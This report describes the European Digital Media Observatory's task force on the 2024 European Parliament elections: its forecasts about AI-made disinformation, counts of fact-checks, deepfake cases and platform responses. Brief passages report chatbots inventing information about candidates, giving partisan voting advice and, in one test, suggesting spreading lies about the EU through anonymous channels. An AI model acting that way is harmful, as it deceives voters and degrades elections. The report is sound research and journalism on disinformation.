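# The European Digital Media Observatory's task force on the 2024 European Parliament elections and its findings on AI-generated disinformation

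## The task force and what it expected of AI, January 2023 to April 2024

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) is an EU-funded network of fact-checkers, researchers and media-literacy experts who track disinformation in Europe. In January 2023 it set up a task force to watch for false and misleading claims before the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024. Voters in 27 countries would choose the members of the Parliament, the EU's only directly elected institution. In the Euronews article *Slovakia's disinformation history serves as a cautionary tale for the EU*, Carter (2024) defined disinformation as false information that people spread deliberately, and often covertly, to influence public opinion or obscure the truth.

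These were the first European Parliament elections since generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, speech or video on request, had become cheap and widely available. Respondents surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as their top concern for the next two years. EDMO made a forecast before the campaign and then counted what its fact-checkers found, so the two can be compared. However, how often fact-checkers found AI-made content, how many people saw it and whether it changed any votes are separate questions, and evidence about one does little to answer the others.

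### EDMO, its hubs and its fact-checkers

EDMO opened in June 2020 and began a second mandate in January 2023. According to EDMO's *D.17 Public Report* (2024), a consortium coordinated by the European University Institute in Florence runs the central project. The other members include the universities of Amsterdam and Aarhus, the Athens Technology Center and Pagella Politica, an Italian fact-checking organisation that coordinates the network's fact-checking. An Executive Board meets monthly to make the strategic decisions. Giovanni Zagni of Pagella Politica holds the board's fact-checking seat, and the hubs elect three of its members each year.

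The hubs are EDMO's national and regional branches. There were 14 during the 2024 campaign, and together they covered every member state. Ireland had its own hub, while another, CEDMO, served several Central European countries. Each hub is a separate consortium, not a field office of the Florence team, and has a funding contract that runs for a limited term. Six of the contracts were due to end in 2025, according to EU Reporter's *New European Digital Media Observatory hub fights disinformation in Ukraine and Moldova*, an article on the launch of a fifteenth hub.

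EDMO's fact-checking network had over 50 independent member organisations in 2024. Members choose which claims to investigate and publish the results themselves. EDMO collects their articles in an archive, which held more than 13,000 fact-checks in 21 languages by October 2024. It also surveys members for a monthly brief on disinformation trends. Its statistics therefore describe what fact-checkers produced. They omit false stories that nobody checked and don't account for how many people each story reached.

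The EU funds the monitoring of false stories that are often about the EU itself, which invites suspicion. EDMO calls itself independent and publishes conflict-of-interest statements from the members of its Executive Board and its Advisory Council, a panel of outside experts.

### Twenty members and a small editorial team

The task force had twenty members. Zagni chaired it and Louise Carnapete-Rinieri of the European University Institute was its secretary. Each of the 14 hubs sent one representative, and the Advisory Council sent three more. Emma Goodman, also of the European University Institute, joined as the expert on media and information literacy, the skills people need to find and judge information. EDMO's *Outputs and outcomes of a community-wide effort*, the task force's final report, lists fact-checkers from newsrooms such as the German news agency dpa and Spain's Maldita.es alongside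 academics and policy researchers.

This spread was useful because a European election is really 27 national elections, with different voting procedures and campaign issues. A false story about postal voting in Germany may mean nothing in Portugal. The task force relied on local people to spot and explain such stories, then worked out which ones crossed borders.

A few people did most of the writing. Tommaso Canetta, deputy director of Pagella Politica and its sister site Facta and coordinator of EDMO's fact-checking, shared responsibility for the main publications with Enzo Panizio, a journalist at the same organisation. From April 2024 these included a weekday bulletin and a weekly summary. With Zagni as chair, people from one Italian fact-checking organisation largely spoke for the task force, although all the members reviewed major reports such as the risk assessment before publication.

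### What the elections of 2023 had looked like

The task force published its first study, on past elections, in late 2023 and a revised edition in March 2024. The study drew on over 1,000 fact-checking articles from thirteen elections in twelve European countries, some in the EU and others only in the Council of Europe, the wider human-rights organisation.

Disinformation turned up in every campaign. Much of it followed national disputes or current news, including the war in Ukraine, the economy, climate policy, immigration and gender, but claims that the vote itself was crooked recurred from country to country. In the Preliminary Risk Assessment that followed, EDMO's *Systemic vulnerabilities, MIL, disinformation threats* (2024), the task force listed the usual variants: voter fraud, rigged counts, faulty electronic or postal voting, odd entries on the electoral roll and foreign meddling.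 The task force concluded that these claims were meant to make the result look invalid and the winners illegitimate.

None of this requires AI, since an old video with a new caption or a bare assertion on Facebook is enough. In June 2024, ABC News' *European Union braces for foreign disinformation as voters head to polls* recalled two hoaxes from 2023 that did not depend on AI but had the last-minute timing that fact-checkers later came to fear from it. Two days before Spain's general election in July, someone registered a copy of a website run by the Madrid authorities and used it to warn of a possible attack on polling stations by ETA, the disbanded Basque separatist group. Two days before Poland's election in October, police went to a polling station after a bogus bomb threat, and social media accounts with links to Russian interference claimed that a device had exploded.

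### The Šimečka recordings

The case that fixed attention on AI came from Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. In the last days of the campaign, recordings spread online of a voice resembling that of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia. EU Neighbours East describes two of them. In one, presented as a phone call with a journalist, the voice discussed a plan to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the country's Roma minority. In the other, it proposed doubling the price of beer after the election. Earlier in the campaign, a rival party had cloned Šimečka's voice for a video advertisement, which included a notice towards the end that the voices were fake.

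The phone call was hard to rebut. A sound file has no background, shadows or source photograph for a fact-checker to trace. EDMO's risk assessment described fabricated audio as difficult to detect and debunk even for experts, and called the Slovak recording only "likely" AI-generated. Šimečka could deny having said the words, but a politician caught in a real plot would also deny it. The call also fitted a story of election theft that Slovak voters, like voters everywhere in the 2023 study, had heard before.

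Many European countries impose an electoral silence just before the vote, when campaigning stops and the media face limits on what they may report. The task force also pointed out that a falsehood spreading online during this period can reach many more people than its correction, because these limits may keep broadcasters and newspapers from carrying the correction as they normally would.

Progressive Slovakia lost the election, but nobody has shown that the fake audio contributed to its defeat. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, noted that the candidate most hurt by disinformation also lost Slovakia's presidential election in April 2024. That candidate, former foreign minister Ivan Korčok, had faced false claims that he planned to send troops to Ukraine. The center added that nobody could prove disinformation was the primary cause of either loss. The historian Heidi Tworek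 cited the Slovak audio in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca. She said it is always very difficult to tell whether such a fake changes anyone's mind. Of AI-made political content in general, she said, "For now, we don't find a lot of evidence that it's persuasive."

To attribute votes to the recordings, a researcher would need to know who heard them, who believed them and how those people would have voted otherwise. It is also hard to isolate the effect of a single item in Slovakia, where, by Carter's account, thousands of media outlets, Facebook pages and Telegram channels repeat Moscow's propaganda or simply spread lies. A voter who distrusted Šimečka on polling day may have done so because of years of such material. The case shows that someone could make a plausible fake of a party leader and release it when a reply was hardest. It is weak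 evidence that AI swung an election, and the task force did not use it that way. It wrote of fakes "potentially influencing" a voter's choice.

A second precedent came from the United States. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received automated phone calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary election. Like the first precedent, this was fake audio released just before a vote.

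### The forecast, technique by technique

The task force set out its expectations in spring 2024 in an article titled *Prebunking AI-generated disinformation ahead of EU elections*. Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a deceptive technique before they encounter it. The article used the Slovak and New Hampshire cases as examples. According to EDMO's later summary, it ranked AI techniques by how convincing a fake each could produce at the time.

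The task force considered audio the main danger because average users could not easily tell a synthetic voice from a real one, and a recording could spread widely before anyone debunked it. Its risk assessment added that fabricated audio was cheaper to make than other fakes and that the tools could easily clone the voices of politicians and candidates. Soon afterwards, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran 240 tests on the most popular voice-cloning tools, using politicians' voices. It concluded in *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) that the tools were "wide-open to abuse in elections".

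Still images and video initially worried the task force less than audio, because the available tools did not yet seem able to produce hyperrealistic results. The risk assessment distinguishes video generated from scratch, which the task force thought "still quite unrealistic", from deepfakes, in which someone alters the face or voice in existing footage. By the time of the assessment, the task force ranked deepfake video with audio as the most worrying formats, since fact-checkers in several EU countries had recently caught many examples. Not all of these concerned elections. The task force linked to a Romanian scam in which Dacian Cioloș, a former prime minister, appeared to promote an investment platform.

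The task force accepted that AI could help people produce large amounts of written disinformation quickly and cheaply, but it also ranked this among the lesser worries because the content was not yet hyperrealistic. That reasoning is weaker for text. Realism is a sensible test for a fake photograph or video, which has to pass for a recording of a real event, but a false news article or a hundred invented comments under a post need only read as if a person wrote them, and language models were capable of that well before 2024. A better argument for ranking text low would have been that disinformation had never been short of writers, but EDMO's summary does not include it.

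The ranking was provisional because it was based on what the tools could do in early 2024. It implied that images and video would become more dangerous as they became more lifelike.

EDMO also acted on the forecast. During 2024 it added a detector for synthetic speech to Truly Media, the online platform on which its members verify content together. The detector gives a recording a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the voice is artificial. The score can guide a fact-checker, but it would be unlikely to settle a dispute about a recording during a campaign. For the public, EDMO published a short guide, *Tips for users to detect AI-generated content*. Its checklist begins by advising readers to see whether fact-checkers have already looked at the item and whether other reliable media confirm the story, which takes no technical skill. EDMO's voter campaign, *#BeElectionSmart*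 (2024), repeated the warning that audio-only deepfakes are "especially hard to verify".

EDMO (2024) reported that one speaker at its annual conference in May 2024 cautioned against sensationalising AI's ability to overturn election results. He was more concerned about subtler influences, such as disinformation tailored to vulnerable groups. Such influences would be much harder for fact-checkers to notice than a fake phone call, because no single item would have to stand out enough to prompt a check.

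### "Medium-high"

The Preliminary Risk Assessment placed AI among the other threats to the election. Panizio edited it, with contributions from Zagni, Canetta and Goodman. It appeared only weeks before the vote, since it discusses the attempt to assassinate Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, on 15 May 2024. The task force rated twelve risks:

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Familiar false stories about the EU and its elections | High |
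| Cyber-attacks on media, online platforms and official systems | High |
| Organised campaigns that spread false content further | High |
| AI-generated disinformation | Medium-high |
| Foul play by politicians and other political figures | Medium-high |
| Low media and information literacy | Medium |
| Declining trust in media | Medium |
| Ineffective campaign rules, especially online | Medium |
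| Physical threats to candidates, activists and others | Medium |
| Lack of inclusion and accessibility | Medium-low |
| Exogenous crises, such as natural disasters or pandemics | Low |
| Problems with counting or voting procedures | Low |

The ratings are judgements based on existing research and the task force members' own evaluations, and the task force gave no formula for turning this evidence into risk levels. It explained in the introduction that the colours in its risk table showed how likely each event was, which makes the three "high" ratings easy to understand. False stories about rigged votes had accompanied every election in the 2023 study. Cyber-attacks had occurred around the previous European elections, in 2019. Coordinated networks of accounts were already operating, and fact-checkers at Ireland's *The Journal* had just exposed one.

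AI fits that scale awkwardly. The task force expected AI-made disinformation to be "low in numbers" and older techniques to be more common, which on likelihood alone would justify a modest rating. It chose a higher level because of the damage that one good fake might do if it appeared too late to answer. For this the assessment relies on the Slovak recording, which it wrongly places before a presidential election. "Medium-high" is best read as a compromise between a small expected number and a large possible harm, so a low count of AI fakes in June would not contradict it.

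The document is not entirely consistent about the danger from AI. In the pages on media literacy and regulation, the task force worried about a "flood" of AI-generated falsehoods. In the executive summary, it warned that deepfakes might mislead voters "on a large scale", but added that the use of AI tools did not seem pervasive so far. Platforms and fact-checkers would need capacity and automation to deal with a flood, whereas a single fake phone call released on the eve of a vote would require a quick verdict from people the public trusts. The categories also overlap, since the task force listed AI among the tools of the coordinated operations that it rated "high".

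In public, Zagni, the task force's chair, did not exaggerate the role of AI. He told Carter, in an interview that Euronews published in late May, that the main disinformation trends before the vote concerned the electoral process, climate and immigration. Fact-checkers were nonetheless preparing for a repeat of what had happened in Slovakia. On 17 May, 45 people from EDMO's fact-checking community and the EU institutions met in Brussels for a conference billed as the "last checkpoint before the vote". An AI-made recording appearing in the final days or hours was among the scenarios that worried the fact-checkers most, and EDMO began to draw up a list of AI experts they could call on if this happened.

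## Monitoring the campaign and counting AI-made fakes, April to June 2024

The task force published its findings in a weekday newsletter, the Disinfo Bulletin, from 8 April to 11 June, two days after the polls closed. The newsletter had been running for more than five weeks when the fact-checkers met in Brussels in mid-May. Each day the editors chose three or four items from material supplied by fact-checkers and hubs in the member states, and summarised them in English.

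### How the reports were made

EDMO's *EU Elections Disinfo Bulletin* (2024) ran to nearly 50 issues and gained over 800 subscribers within a few weeks, according to EDMO's final report on the task force. The subscribers worked in EU institutions, national governments, universities and fact-checking organisations, so the bulletin served professionals more than voters. A typical item explained a false story, linked to the fact-checks that refuted it and often listed the countries where it had appeared. The editors also drew on Elections24Check, a database run by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), a separate association whose members largely overlap with those of EDMO's network.

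Each week the team summarised this material in Weekly Insights and Early Warnings. The nine issues analysed 22 false narratives. EDMO defines a narrative as a clear message that emerges from a consistent set of false items, so refuting one item may not end the narrative. The issues also contained 27 early warnings, based on the observation that false stories follow the news. For example, after the US Senate approved new military aid for Ukraine, the team warned that claims about EU troops fighting there would multiply, and they did. EDMO considers that the warnings were "often" right, but it did not publish a count of how many were right or wrong. In the last issue, on 6 June, EDMO warned that AI-made pictures, video, audio or text might appear a few hours before the vote, as in earlier elections in Poland, Slovakia and Croatia.

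Only the monthly brief contained statistics. EDMO totalled the month's articles from its members' questionnaires and calculated the percentage about each of several topics, such as Ukraine or climate change, and the percentage about content made with AI. Because AI is a technique and not a topic, one article could count towards both the AI figure and a topic figure. The briefs usually came out two or three weeks into the following month, or later. EDMO published the May brief early, on 6 June, the first day of voting, to inform people before most of them voted. That brief therefore stops a week before the voting days. The June brief, published on 11 July, covers them.

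### More false stories about the EU

EDMO began to count false stories about the EU a year before the election. CEDMO's *New EDMO Fact-checking Brief is Out!* (2023) reports that 53 of 1,361 fact-checks in May 2023, or 4%, dealt with such stories. The share was 5% in January 2024, according to EDMO's *As the farmers' protests gain traction in the public debate in January* (2024), and then rose to 15% in May, the highest since the count began. Most of these stories repeated familiar claims that soldiers from EU countries were dying in Ukraine, that the EU's climate laws would ruin farmers or ban car repairs, that migrants were taking power, and that the vote was rigged. In Germany, people claimed that ballots with a hole or a cut corner were invalid, when these features help blind voters use a template. In Italy, a rumour spread that low turnout would trigger a referendum on leaving the EU.

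Some of the increase may reflect where fact-checkers were looking, since more checking of EU topics would raise the share even if the number of falsehoods had not changed. In Belgium and the Netherlands, for instance, eight news organisations had about twenty people working full-time on politicians' claims in the final part of the campaign. Even so, the rise is large, and it contrasts with the figures for AI.

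### Fifty-nine fact-checks in May

EDMO's brief for May, *EU-related disinformation keeps growing before the EU Parliament elections* (2024), covers 1,643 fact-checks reported by 34 organisations. Of these, 59 concerned AI-generated content, or 3.6%, which EDMO rounded to 4%. The brief also recorded 250 fact-checks about the EU, more than four times as many. The table gives the figures for the first half of 2024. The AI shares are calculated from EDMO's counts, except for February, for which the only figure is the rounded one EDMO repeated in its March brief.

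| Month in 2024 | Organisations replying | Fact-checks | On AI content | AI share | EU-related share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 34 | 1,490 | 59 | 4.0% | 5% |
| February | – | – | – | about 5% | – |
| March | 36 | 1,729 | 87 | 5.0% | 8% |
| April | 36 | 1,716 | 77 | 4.5% | 11% |
| May | 34 | 1,643 | 59 | 3.6% | 15% |
| June | 34 | 1,750 | 67 | 3.8% | 12% |

As the election approached, the number of fact-checks about AI fakes fell by about a third between March and May, while the number about the EU rose by 85%. The share of fact-checks about AI fakes was also no higher than when EDMO started counting. According to CEDMO's *EDMO Starts Monitoring Disinformation Generated by AI* (2023), that share was 5% in March 2023, or 47 of 1,006 articles from 23 organisations.

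The smaller changes between months deserve little weight. EDMO's *EU-related disinformation peaks in April* (2024) gives the April share as 5%, although 77 of 1,716 is just under 4.5%. The organisations that answered the questionnaire also varied from month to month. The German news agency dpa, for example, contributed in April and June but is missing from the list for May. April and May differ by only 18 articles, and a few absent newsrooms could account for some of that difference.

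EDMO considered the May figure consistent with its forecast that AI content would not circulate on a massive scale before the vote, and attributed this to the limits of the available technology.

EDMO's June brief, *Post-election disinformation suggests election rigging in June* (2024), gives no sign of a last-minute surge in AI-made fakes. Of the month's 1,750 fact-checks, 67 concerned AI, but the brief does not separate the four voting days from the rest of June. EDMO's one example of an AI fake that month was about football. The video used a cloned voice and purported to come from a well-known press agency. It claimed that UEFA, European football's governing body, had banned the Slovak flag from matches at Euro 2024 because it resembled Russia's.

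EDMO did not break down the AI fact-checks by topic, so the briefs don't show how many of the 59 in May concerned the EU or its election. The number about the election was probably much smaller than 59.

### The fakes behind the figures

Several of the AI items in the Disinfo Bulletin concerned other elections. On 9 April it reported, without describing the videos, that people had used deepfakes to try to discredit the candidates in Slovakia's presidential election, which had ended the previous weekend. On 5 June it summarised ADMO's study of generative AI in Croatia's parliamentary election that April. ADMO, the hub for Croatia and Slovenia, found fakes aimed at Croatia's leading politicians, mainly on TikTok and X, and judged their effect on the result minimal.

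The most prominent cases about the war in Ukraine were altered videos of foreign officials. Such videos had appeared before the bulletin began. In EDMO's brief for March, *Macron's words and Crocus' terrorist attack boost disinformation about Ukraine* (2024), the leading AI example was a deepfake of Oleksiy Danilov, then secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. The Russian television channel NTV broadcast it a few hours after gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow, and Danilov appeared to praise the killings. In May, a similar video appeared to show Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, explaining why the United States supported Nazism in Ukraine. On 7 June, the bulletin reported a third video, found in Greece, which used footage of a press conference about the war between Israel and Hamas. It had been altered with AI tools so that Matthew Miller, a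 US State Department spokesman, seemed to justify a Ukrainian attack on the Russian city of Belgorod by saying that no civilians lived there.

These videos were only indirectly related to the election. Support for Ukraine was a campaign issue, and a voter who believed the videos might have thought worse of parties that favoured it. Other AI-generated items had even less to do with the election. People shared an AI-generated photograph, supposedly of the 2024 Eurovision Song Contest winners, beside a picture of ABBA, who won in 1974, to suggest that the contest had become decadent. On 10 June the bulletin described a Russian film that targeted the Paris Olympics and was made to discredit the International Olympic Committee. Its narrator was a synthetic voice imitating the actor Tom Cruise. The case came from research by Microsoft, which EU DisinfoLab, a disinformation research group, also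 covered in its newsletter.

Most of the other AI-made fakes in the monthly briefs were still images. The January examples included images of protesting farmers and of the American politician Nikki Haley behind bars, along with altered videos of the Eiffel Tower in flames. In March people used an AI image of the Louvre's glass pyramid on fire to accuse immigrants of arson. In April people used fake images to exaggerate anti-immigration protests in Ireland and to attack politicians in Greece.

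None of the bulletin's items describes a deepfake of a candidate for the European Parliament. In May the editors reported a "doctored" image from Portugal that appeared to show Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, under arrest in the Parliament. She was seeking a second term as Commission president but was not standing for a seat. In April they listed "fabricated" magazine covers that mocked French president Emmanuel Macron, who was not a candidate either, along with false photos and videos of him kissing Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, or dancing in a disco in the 1980s. These items should not be added to the AI tally, because the editors did not mention AI in either case and people could have produced such material with ordinary editing software or, for the videos, with footage of somebody else.

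The absence of fakes of candidates from the bulletin is informative because the editors were looking for them and had good reason to report any they found, but it does not prove that none existed. The bulletin carried only three or four items a day for 27 countries, so the editors might have left out a crude deepfake of a minor candidate in one constituency.

### Chatbots and covert operations

The bulletin also covered uses of AI very different from faked videos, including chatbots that gave wrong answers. On 30 May the editors reported a test in which Correctiv, a German investigative and fact-checking organisation, put political questions to Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT. None of the three correctly identified the leading German candidates in the European election. They also invented information and recommended Telegram channels that did not exist.

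Earlier in the month, a Belgian reporter had found that Snapchat's chatbot was giving young users voting advice, recommending some parties and labelling others controversial. In another investigation, chatbots were asked for campaign tactics, and one repeatedly suggested spreading lies about the EU through anonymous channels, for example that the EU wanted to ban "our cheese".

Wrong answers like those Correctiv found can occur without anyone intending to deceive. Each answer reaches one person in a private conversation, leaving no public post for a fact-checker to find. A thousand voters could therefore receive the wrong names for their candidates without adding any articles to EDMO's AI share. Correctiv's test did not measure how many voters asked such questions.

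On 30 May, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that covert operations based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models to write social media posts, translate and edit articles and set up chatbots on Telegram. One was Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign that imitates the websites of Western media. Its operators had generated comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish, written headlines and turned news articles into Facebook posts. According to OpenAI, the operations struggled to gain much of an audience.

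Here AI was used for translation and basic copywriting. Fact-checkers who found a false article on an imitation of a German news site would debunk it as that. They would have no reason to classify it as AI-generated unless they had information like OpenAI's, which comes from the company's internal systems. So the AI share could remain at 4% even if the people behind a campaign like Doppelganger used AI every day.

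One of the most widespread false stories of the spring may be an example. In April a claim circulated that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, King Charles III's private residence. EDMO's account does not mention AI, but the headline of the Romanian fact-check it links to describes the story as made with AI's help. In a monthly survey, such a case could easily be treated as an ordinary false story about Ukraine.

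### What the AI share leaves out

The AI share of fact-checks can differ widely from AI's share of falsehoods or of views. Suppose fact-checkers publish 1,000 articles in a month and 40 of them are about AI content, an AI share of 4%. If 25 of those 40 cover the same deepfake video, which spread through many countries, and the other 15 each cover a different fake, there are 16 separate AI fakes. If the remaining 960 articles cover 600 falsehoods made by other means, AI accounts for 16 of 616 falsehoods, or 2.6%.

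Suppose also that the video drew 5 million views, the 15 smaller AI fakes 2,000 each and the 600 other falsehoods 10,000 each. AI content would then have received 46% of all the views. If the video had drawn only 2,000 views, that share would have been about 0.5%, but EDMO would report 4% in both cases. If people had used a chatbot to write 100 of the 600 other falsehoods and no fact-checker had noticed, the actual share of the month's falsehoods involving AI would have been 19%.

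The numbers in this example are invented, but the differences in scale are realistic. A post claiming that the Catalan regional election had been suspended got 24,000 views, according to the bulletin. A single investigation by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es covered 165 paid ads for cryptocurrency scams, which X had displayed 76 million times. Claims are also often duplicated. By late May, fact-checkers had found one false claim, that the wife of Robert Fico's attacker was Ukrainian, in nine EU countries.

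EDMO's briefs contain one rough indication of reach. Each lists the four or five false stories that had circulated most widely in the EU, based on fact-checkers' reports. The five briefs for January and for March to June list 21 such stories, and EDMO identified two of them as deepfakes: the Danilov video in March and the Jean-Pierre video in May. That is about 10%, roughly twice the AI share of fact-checks. The sample is tiny, and the ranking depends on fact-checkers' impressions because EDMO had no audience figures. Still, it fits CEDMO's remark in 2023 that the few AI fakes of that March had spread widely across the EU. The low count of AI fakes doesn't rule out that many people saw a few of them.

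Fact-checkers may favour AI fakes because these are new and make good stories, or avoid them because they take longer to check. EDMO's figures do not show which tendency was stronger. Anonymous accounts in a pro-Russian operation known as Matrioska also tried to influence what fact-checkers investigated, flooding them with requests to verify baseless claims about Ukraine and NATO, apparently to waste their time.

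AI-generated content is also hard to recognise. EFCSN's *How to spot and understand AI-generated or digitally altered content* (2024) describes technical aids such as detection software as "far from perfect". Text is especially difficult. The bulletin's editors summarised a 2023 experiment in which 697 people judged tweets written by humans and by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model already outdated by 2024. Participants struggled to tell the two apart and believed false tweets more often when GPT-3 had written them. EDMO's briefs give no rule for doubtful cases, so each organisation presumably decided for itself what to report as AI-generated. Fact-checkers also learn of messages in private chat groups only if a recipient passes them on.

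Some campaign material lay outside the fact-checkers' usual work. Alliance4Europe's *Collaborative Defense*, an account of joint efforts against disinformation around the election, mentions continuing work on unlabelled AI-generated images in the campaign. An invented picture of a menacing crowd on a party's poster may mislead people about what their country looks like. But if the party attaches no claim to the picture, a fact-checker may find nothing to rate as false, and EDMO would then not count the image.

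## What the task force concluded about the effect on the election

EDMO concluded that no major disinformation incident occurred in the last days before the vote. It did not conclude that AI had no effect on the result, and it had no voter data that could have supported that claim.

### What EDMO wrote

While voting was under way, the Disinfo Bulletin reported that false claims of fraud and calls to abstain did not appear to have grown into major, Europe-wide campaigns. Its last issue, on 11 June, reported no significant last-minute incidents, but added that the lack of a major incident was not reason enough to celebrate. Among the smaller incidents, a well-known conspiracy theorist in Italy called a candidate's 176,000 votes "anomalous" because they came from only two constituencies, but she had stood only in those two.

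None of this was specifically about AI. EDMO had predicted that AI fakes would be scarce, and in its May brief it attributed the scarcity to the limits of the available technology. EDMO made this claim in passing and offered no evidence for it. It also warned that a damaging audio deepfake might still appear in the final hours.

The task force's final report of July 2024, EDMO's *Task Force on the 2024 European Parliament Elections*, groups the main findings under four headings: the rising share of false stories about the EU, the main narratives, coordinated and foreign influence, and events that set off waves of falsehoods, such as the shooting of Robert Fico. AI has no heading of its own and comes up in the main findings only in a sentence about the covert operations that had used OpenAI's tools, "apparently without much benefit". The task force had rated AI a medium-high risk a few weeks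 before the vote, but this brief mention is consistent with what the fact-checkers had found.

The report closes with an article by Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates EDMO's fact-checking. EDMO notes on its website that the article's views are his own. Canetta wrote in *EU Elections 2024* that public awareness and the readiness of institutions, platforms and fact-checkers "could have deterred malicious actors from any major attempt" in the last days and hours. He did not mention AI. His article, the rest of the final report, the bulletin and the May brief contain no measurement of an effect on votes.

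### The safeguards

The main tool for emergencies was the Rapid Response System, which let fact-checkers and civil society groups flag serious election cases to the large platforms for quick review. It was part of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments by platforms and other organisations. An EDMO representative co-chaired the working group that created the system.

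The system's users sent 18 notifications before the vote: seven to Meta, six to YouTube and five to TikTok. The platforms replied to all of them, in nine cases only orally. They removed or banned content or accounts, wholly or in part, in 12 cases. They found no breach of their rules in three cases, added a label in two, and combined a label with other measures in one. X was not a signatory of the code at the time, so EDMO contacted it separately. Two of the four notifications to X led to a partial removal or ban, and X did not address the other two.

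These figures do not show how many cases involved AI. According to the European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024), a memo for a meeting of national election authorities, one notification could include several pieces of content. The cases included political advertising and accounts that impersonated politicians.

EDMO thought the system had generally performed well, but pointed out that without a major incident nobody could judge how it would handle one. It also disliked the high proportion of removals. It preferred labels that give users more information, since deleting a post without explanation invites accusations of censorship and can make a martyr of the person who posted it.

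The second safeguard was the pool of AI experts that EDMO had begun to assemble in May. The experts volunteered to be on call from 3 to 10 June, and EFCSN, the fact-checkers' association, helped to recruit more of them and prepare the forms. The pool was meant to provide a consensus from specialists in several countries, because opponents can more easily discredit or harass one or two experts from the same country. The fact-checkers never needed the pool, so the Commission's memo is misleading when it states that the pool "assisted" the task force.

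### What the platforms left alone

Both safeguards were designed for a few exceptional cases. The platforms handled ordinary falsehoods much less consistently. For *Platform Response to Disinformation during the EU Election 2024* (2024), the Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es manually checked 1,321 posts from 26 countries that European fact-checkers had debunked between 1 February and 6 June. The platforms had taken no visible action on 45% of them according to the report's summary, or 43% according to its more detailed table. The rates varied greatly between platforms.

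| Platform | Posts with no visible action | Most common visible measure, as a share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 11% | Label linking to a fact-check (77%) |
| Instagram | 29% | Label linking to a fact-check (56%) |
| TikTok | 60% | Removal (32%) |
| X | 71% | Note written by other users (14%) |
| YouTube | 76% | Information panel or label on the source (10% each) |

Platforms took no visible action on 56% of falsehoods about the integrity of the election, a higher share than average. The 20 most-viewed posts that the platforms left alone had more than 1.5 million views each, and 18 of them were on X.

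The study may have undercounted the platforms' actions, because Maldita.es could not see whether a platform had shown a post to fewer people. It may also have overcounted them, because users may have deleted some of the posts recorded as removed. The sample included items that fact-checkers had rated as AI-generated, but the study gives no separate figure for them. Even so, people who posted a falsehood on X or YouTube that spring could reasonably expect it to stay up without comment from the platform.

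### A test case in Croatia

Croatia held a parliamentary election on 17 April, after a one-month campaign. *Generative AI Use and Disinformation during the Croatian Parliament Elections 2024* (Brautović and Roško, 2024) lists 19 AI-made items found through a search of three fact-checking organisations' databases. All 19 came from one organisation, DU-CHECK, or from leads it had found, so a search of only the other two, Faktograf and the news agency AFP, would have missed them. EDMO's monthly figures, which include AFP's work, could have missed similar material elsewhere.

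Sixteen of the items were synthetic audio laid over video, mostly with no attempt to match the speaker's lips. Many came from a single TikTok account whose owner described its content as "shitposting". They showed Prime Minister Andrej Plenković and President Zoran Milanović trading insults or talking in teenage slang. A clip in which Milanović seemed to discuss his fondness for slot machines had 21,000 views. Another item, an Instagram advertisement, imitated Plenković's voice to sell shares in the oil company INA. When Brautović and Roško finished their report, 18 of the 19 items were still online and none had a label.

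Brautović and Roško concluded that AI had a limited impact on the result. This is plausible, since the collection was largely jokes, but it is a judgement, because they had figures for views and shares but no data on voters. Their entries under "effect" are guesses, such as "likely to cause confusion or laughter".

SEE Check's *Elections and the use of AI* also reports that Croatia did not repeat the "Slovak scenario". The recording leaked there a few days before the vote was real. The weekly *Nacional* published secretly recorded remarks in which Plenković insulted other politicians at a closed party meeting, and he did not dispute their authenticity. EDMO had nevertheless cited Croatia as a precedent when it warned of AI fakes in the last hours before the European vote.

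### The Commission's assessments

The first official assessment came in July 2024. It knew of no major or systemic incidents, "probably" because of the high level of preparedness, according to Brussels Signal's *No evidence of major disinformation incidents during EU elections, Commission admits* (2024). Stieffatre, in *European elections avoided pitfall of massive online disinformation, according to EDPB report*, noted that platforms such as Meta had improved their moderation policies, but that the assessment could not directly link the changes to the Commission's guidelines.

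The European Commission was more confident a year after the election. Its *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) states that measures taken by the EU and its member states "helped to ensure" a smooth election without major incidents. Turnout was 50.74%, almost the same as in 2019, but stable turnout doesn't establish that the measures helped. The Commission would need a comparison with a similar election that lacked them.

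In its October 2024 memo, the European Commission states that people did not seem to have used AI "to a large extent" during the election. This agrees with EDMO's findings but does not independently confirm them, because the Commission relied partly on EDMO's figure of 4%. The Commission also cited Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, which all judged that AI had brought influence operations little benefit. These companies can see activity that outsiders cannot, but they also have a commercial interest in reporting that their products did little harm.

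### The parties' own images

The same memo describes a use of AI that can easily be missing from fact-checkers' figures. Researchers from the Digital Forensic Research Lab, Alliance4Europe and AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, collected 131 cases of political parties sharing unlabelled AI-generated content. The main users were France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega. Many of the images showed EU flags and institutions, and others accompanied attacks on President Macron and Valérie Hayer, a French member of the European Parliament. Lega ran some of its images as advertisements, which reached an estimated 3 million users of Meta's platforms.

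European political parties had signed a code of conduct for the election that asked for clear labels on AI content. When the Commission surveyed national parties, most said or implied that they had not used AI in their campaign materials. Only one, from the Netherlands, confirmed using AI, and it said it had labelled the content. Researchers learned more by looking through the parties' accounts than the Commission did from its survey.

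The 131 cases cannot be added to EDMO's 59 fact-checks for May, because the cases are posts and the fact-checks are articles. Not all the images were false in the sense a fact-checker would use. But the audience of 3 million people was far larger than that of most of the Croatian clips, and the advertisements came from a party seeking votes. It is not known how many of those people changed their minds.

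### Viral cases in France and the EU

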